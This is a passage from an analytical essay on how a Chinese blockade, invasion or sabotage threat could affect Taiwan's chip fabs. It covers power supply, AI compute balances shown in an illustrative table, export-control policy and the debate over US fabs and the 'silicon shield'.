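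The model probably overestimates chip output in other ways too. It cuts output gradually as electricity falls, while a real fab can lose wafers in a power interruption of less than a second. It also includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025, removing about 6% of the island's generating capacity. And Taiwan might not give the fabs priority for electricity. The Taipei Times reported in May 2026 that Taiwan's power company, Taipower, said it treats all industrial users equally.

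That is a peacetime policy, and the government would have a strong reason to change it. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told the newspaper that Taiwan's GDP would fall by 12.5% if it could not export chips. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* notes that Taiwan has favoured strategic industries in past shortages, but predicts that this protection would be temporary.

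*Power Under Pressure* (2025), a panel at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, discussed "Energy Siege", an exercise in which China tries to make Taiwan give in without all-out war. Fox News reported that two of the foundation's researchers estimated such a siege could halve Taiwan's electricity within weeks and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

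### Why a blockade could deliver working fabs

A blockade would halt production while TSMC still controlled the fabs, so the company could shut them down in an orderly way, store its chemicals, and keep its staff and records together. If Taiwan then gave in, China would gain control of fabs in better condition than any it could capture by fighting. Fewer people would also have died, so the engineers would have less reason to turn against China.

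A Taiwanese threat to wreck the fabs before surrendering would be as hard to believe as a threat to wreck them after a conquest. A shut-off by ASML would be easier to believe, but the Dutch government might hesitate because the shut-off would punish a population that was still trading and perhaps partly governing itself.

China could also exempt its own trade from a blockade. Cancian's team first assumed that China would stop all trade across the strait, but trade experts pointed out that this would hurt China too, because its factories turn Taiwanese chips into much more valuable products. The team therefore let this trade continue as normal at the lowest level of escalation in its model. China could keep receiving ordinary Taiwanese chips while other customers waited. The report compares this to the American Civil War, when the Union let cotton through its blockade to supply northern mills.

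Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said on a panel about the games that China could call its action a quarantine, which in his view is not an act of war. China could justify the quarantine as enforcing its own law on chipmaking or chip exports. Other governments would then find it harder to decide when to respond.

However, the games do not show that a blockade would be an easy way to get the fabs. Casualties ran into the thousands even at lower levels of escalation. A failed blockade could also lead to an invasion. Jacob Heim of the RAND Corporation, who played on the China team, said that confidence in an invasion gave his team more freedom to escalate. Cancian's report describes a blockade as a poor way to start an invasion, since it alerts other countries and uses up forces, but a government whose blockade had failed might invade anyway.

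### Why China might want the fabs to stop

In October 2022, three weeks after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the technology analyst Ben Thompson warned in Stratechery's *Chips and China* that the restrictions could put Taiwan in more danger. He wrote that China had a good reason to leave TSMC alone because it needed the company's best chips. If China could no longer buy them, it would lose less by attacking and could hurt the United States by disabling TSMC.

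Thompson thought older chips might be the greater American weakness. In 2019 the United States had 9% of the market for chips made with processes coarser than 45 nm, compared with China's 23%. For chips between 28 and 45 nm, the shares were 6% and 19%. American companies were only a few years behind TSMC in advanced chips, but they had little capacity to make the cheap ones used in cars and appliances.

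The analyst Claus Aasholm went further, suggesting that China's plan might be to eradicate the chip industry in Taiwan "and beyond". Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* gives his figures for shares of world chip capacity: 28% for South Korea, 22% for Taiwan and 12% for China. The article says China's share would rise to about a third if a war removed South Korean and Taiwanese capacity, but on those figures it would be 24%. If only Taiwan's fabs stopped, it would be about 15%, which would hardly make China dominant. Aasholm presents the idea as a scenario, not a forecast.

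The case for destruction is stronger for AI processors. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American companies would lose most of their new AI computing power, while China would still have the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might be worth. Suppose American companies start with 100 units of AI computing power and add 60 a year, 54 of them from Taiwan. China starts with 15 and adds 12 a year, half from SMIC and half bought from companies that use TSMC. Suppose also that China could run captured fabs at a quarter of their normal output. The table leaves out damage from the war, new fabs elsewhere and chips that wear out.

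| After three years | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's fabs keep running as now | 280 | 51 | 5.5 times |
| The fabs stop | 118 | 33 | 3.6 times |
| China captures the fabs and runs them at a quarter of normal output | 118 | 78 | 1.5 times |

Stopping the fabs would narrow the American lead, but China would have less computing power than if it had stayed at peace. China would also still be behind, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. A Chinese leader who feared that the United States was about to win an AI race would therefore gain less from destroying TSMC than one would expect from the trade in new chips alone. The gain would grow as the old chips wore out.

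Capturing the fabs would be worth more to China than destroying them if its engineers could get even modest output from them. A threat to wreck the fabs would remove that extra gain, so it could influence China even if China were also tempted to destroy them. But the threat could not remove the advantage China would get from slowing its American rival, and carrying it out would help China gain that advantage.

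### What China would still lose

China needs Taiwan's chips itself, which is the main reason to doubt that it wants to end their supply. McKinsey estimated in 2022 that a complete loss of those chips would reduce China's economic output by 16% and that of the United States by 11%. China has become better at making chips since then, but in mid-2026 SMIC's foundry revenue was still less than a tenth of TSMC's.

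China's lost output would be mostly phones, computers, cars and other goods it assembles. Because of export controls, AI processors are a small part of what it buys from Taiwan. China could therefore depend less on Taiwan for AI than the United States does, yet suffer more across its whole economy. How its leaders weighed the two would depend on whether they were thinking about next year's exports or military power in ten years.

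Destroying the fabs would also damage what China says it wants, since it claims the Taiwanese as its own people and would have to govern and employ them afterwards. The organisers of the CSIS games made the same assumption. In the free-play games, they told the China team to reunite Taiwan while keeping Chinese losses and damage to Taiwan's economy as low as possible, so the games cannot show what China would do if it wanted to ruin that economy.

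Thompson and Aasholm reason from market shares and incentives, and cite no Chinese plans or other public evidence that Beijing has chosen destruction over capture. Still, Chinese forces could stop the fabs without meaning to destroy them. At the highest level of escalation in the CSIS games, China could bomb Taiwan's power plants, and a fab without power for weeks would be hard to restart.

### How the growth of AI changes the choice

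Demand for AI chips gives China more reason to want the fabs for itself, to deny them to the United States, or to keep the peace and go on buying from them. A threat of sabotage affects each aim differently.

| China's aim | Effect of the growth of AI | Effect of a threat to wreck the fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the fabs | Their capacity is worth more, and building it elsewhere takes years | Makes an attack less attractive, if China believes it |
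| Deny them to the United States | American companies lose more if they cannot get new chips | Little, and it could make an attack more attractive |
| Keep buying and wait | Access to advanced chips is worth more, if Washington allows it | Little, since China already prefers peace |

A captured line that made AI chips badly could still be very useful to a government with no other way to get them. This strengthens the case for threatening to destroy the fabs, because China would have more to lose if they were destroyed.

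If China mainly wanted to slow the United States down, a believable threat to destroy the fabs could encourage an attack instead of deterring it. In the payoff example used for the "Broken Nest" proposal, this happens once the benefit China sees in America's losses exceeds its own losses plus the value of capturing the fabs. China would need an extreme view of the AI race to reach that point, but such a view is more plausible now than when McKinney and Harris wrote in 2021.

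China may be most tempted to deny Taiwan's chips to the United States in the next few years, before more of TSMC's Arizona fabs open. Each fab that opens outside Taiwan reduces how much of the American chip supply China could cut off by stopping production on the island. Waiting also has advantages for China, since its own chipmakers are improving.

### Whether selling chips to China lowers the risk

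Thompson, McKinney, and Pham and Scholten all suggest that China stays at peace partly because it depends on foreign chips. If so, selling China more chips should make an attack less likely. In January 2026 the United States eased the rules on selling China Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes, and this gave China a new reason to want the fabs running.

Thompson also expected the controls to push China towards independence. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and demanding customers helped TSMC improve. Selling Nvidia's chips to these companies would take some business away from Chinese chipmakers and might keep China dependent for longer.

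The argument against selling chips to China is that they help its military and AI companies as soon as they arrive, while any effect on the risk of war is uncertain. In the invented example, China buys 18 units of computing power from TSMC's customers over three years. Without those sales, it would have 33 units instead of 51, and the United States would have 8.5 times as much computing power as China instead of 5.5 times. China could also stockpile the chips and attack later, when it had less to lose.

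Thompson wrote that the deterrent would be gone once China could make its own chips, and he accepted that the controls would hurt Chinese AI in the medium term. Selling chips to China therefore looks most useful as a way to gain time, and only if China does not use that time to replace Taiwan as its supplier. The sales would also have to be reliable, because China has little reason to stay at peace for the sake of the supply if it expects Washington to cut it off soon.

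### American fabs and the silicon shield

Many Taiwanese worry that moving production to the United States will weaken the silicon shield, because Americans would have less reason to defend an island whose chips they no longer needed. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities who opposes sending American forces to defend Taiwan, reasons similarly but welcomes the result. On the CSIS panel in July 2025, she said that losing access to Taiwan's ports would affect America's chip supply, but that the country could "invest around" this.

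Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears the opposite effect. He accepts that American fabs should, in theory, reduce US dependence on foreign suppliers in a crisis. But he argues that TSMC's investment of roughly $250 billion could give the United States a large economic stake in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like "a large bribe" to strengthen the shield. Like Kavanagh, he does not think the fabs would justify a war with China, so he sees a stronger shield as a danger to Americans.

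Goldstein's concern fits the next few years better than Kavanagh's argument does. The Arizona fabs still depend on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and most of their packaging. An attack on the island would disrupt them too, which gives their customers and the politicians who supported them another reason to care about Taiwan. Kavanagh's argument will become stronger if Arizona can package its own chips and develop its workforce without Taiwan's help, but that will take years.

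Both arguments depend on chips weighing heavily in an American decision to fight. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, who was on the same panel as Kavanagh, was less concerned with Taiwan's value to the American economy than with what China would do next if no one stopped it from redrawing borders. A president who agreed with her would defend Taiwan regardless of where the fabs were.

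American fabs also make a US threat to sabotage Taiwan's fabs more credible, because the less the United States needs those fabs, the less it would lose by destroying them. China would find the threat easier to believe, but so would the Taiwanese, who would have more reason to fear that their main ally was preparing to manage without them.
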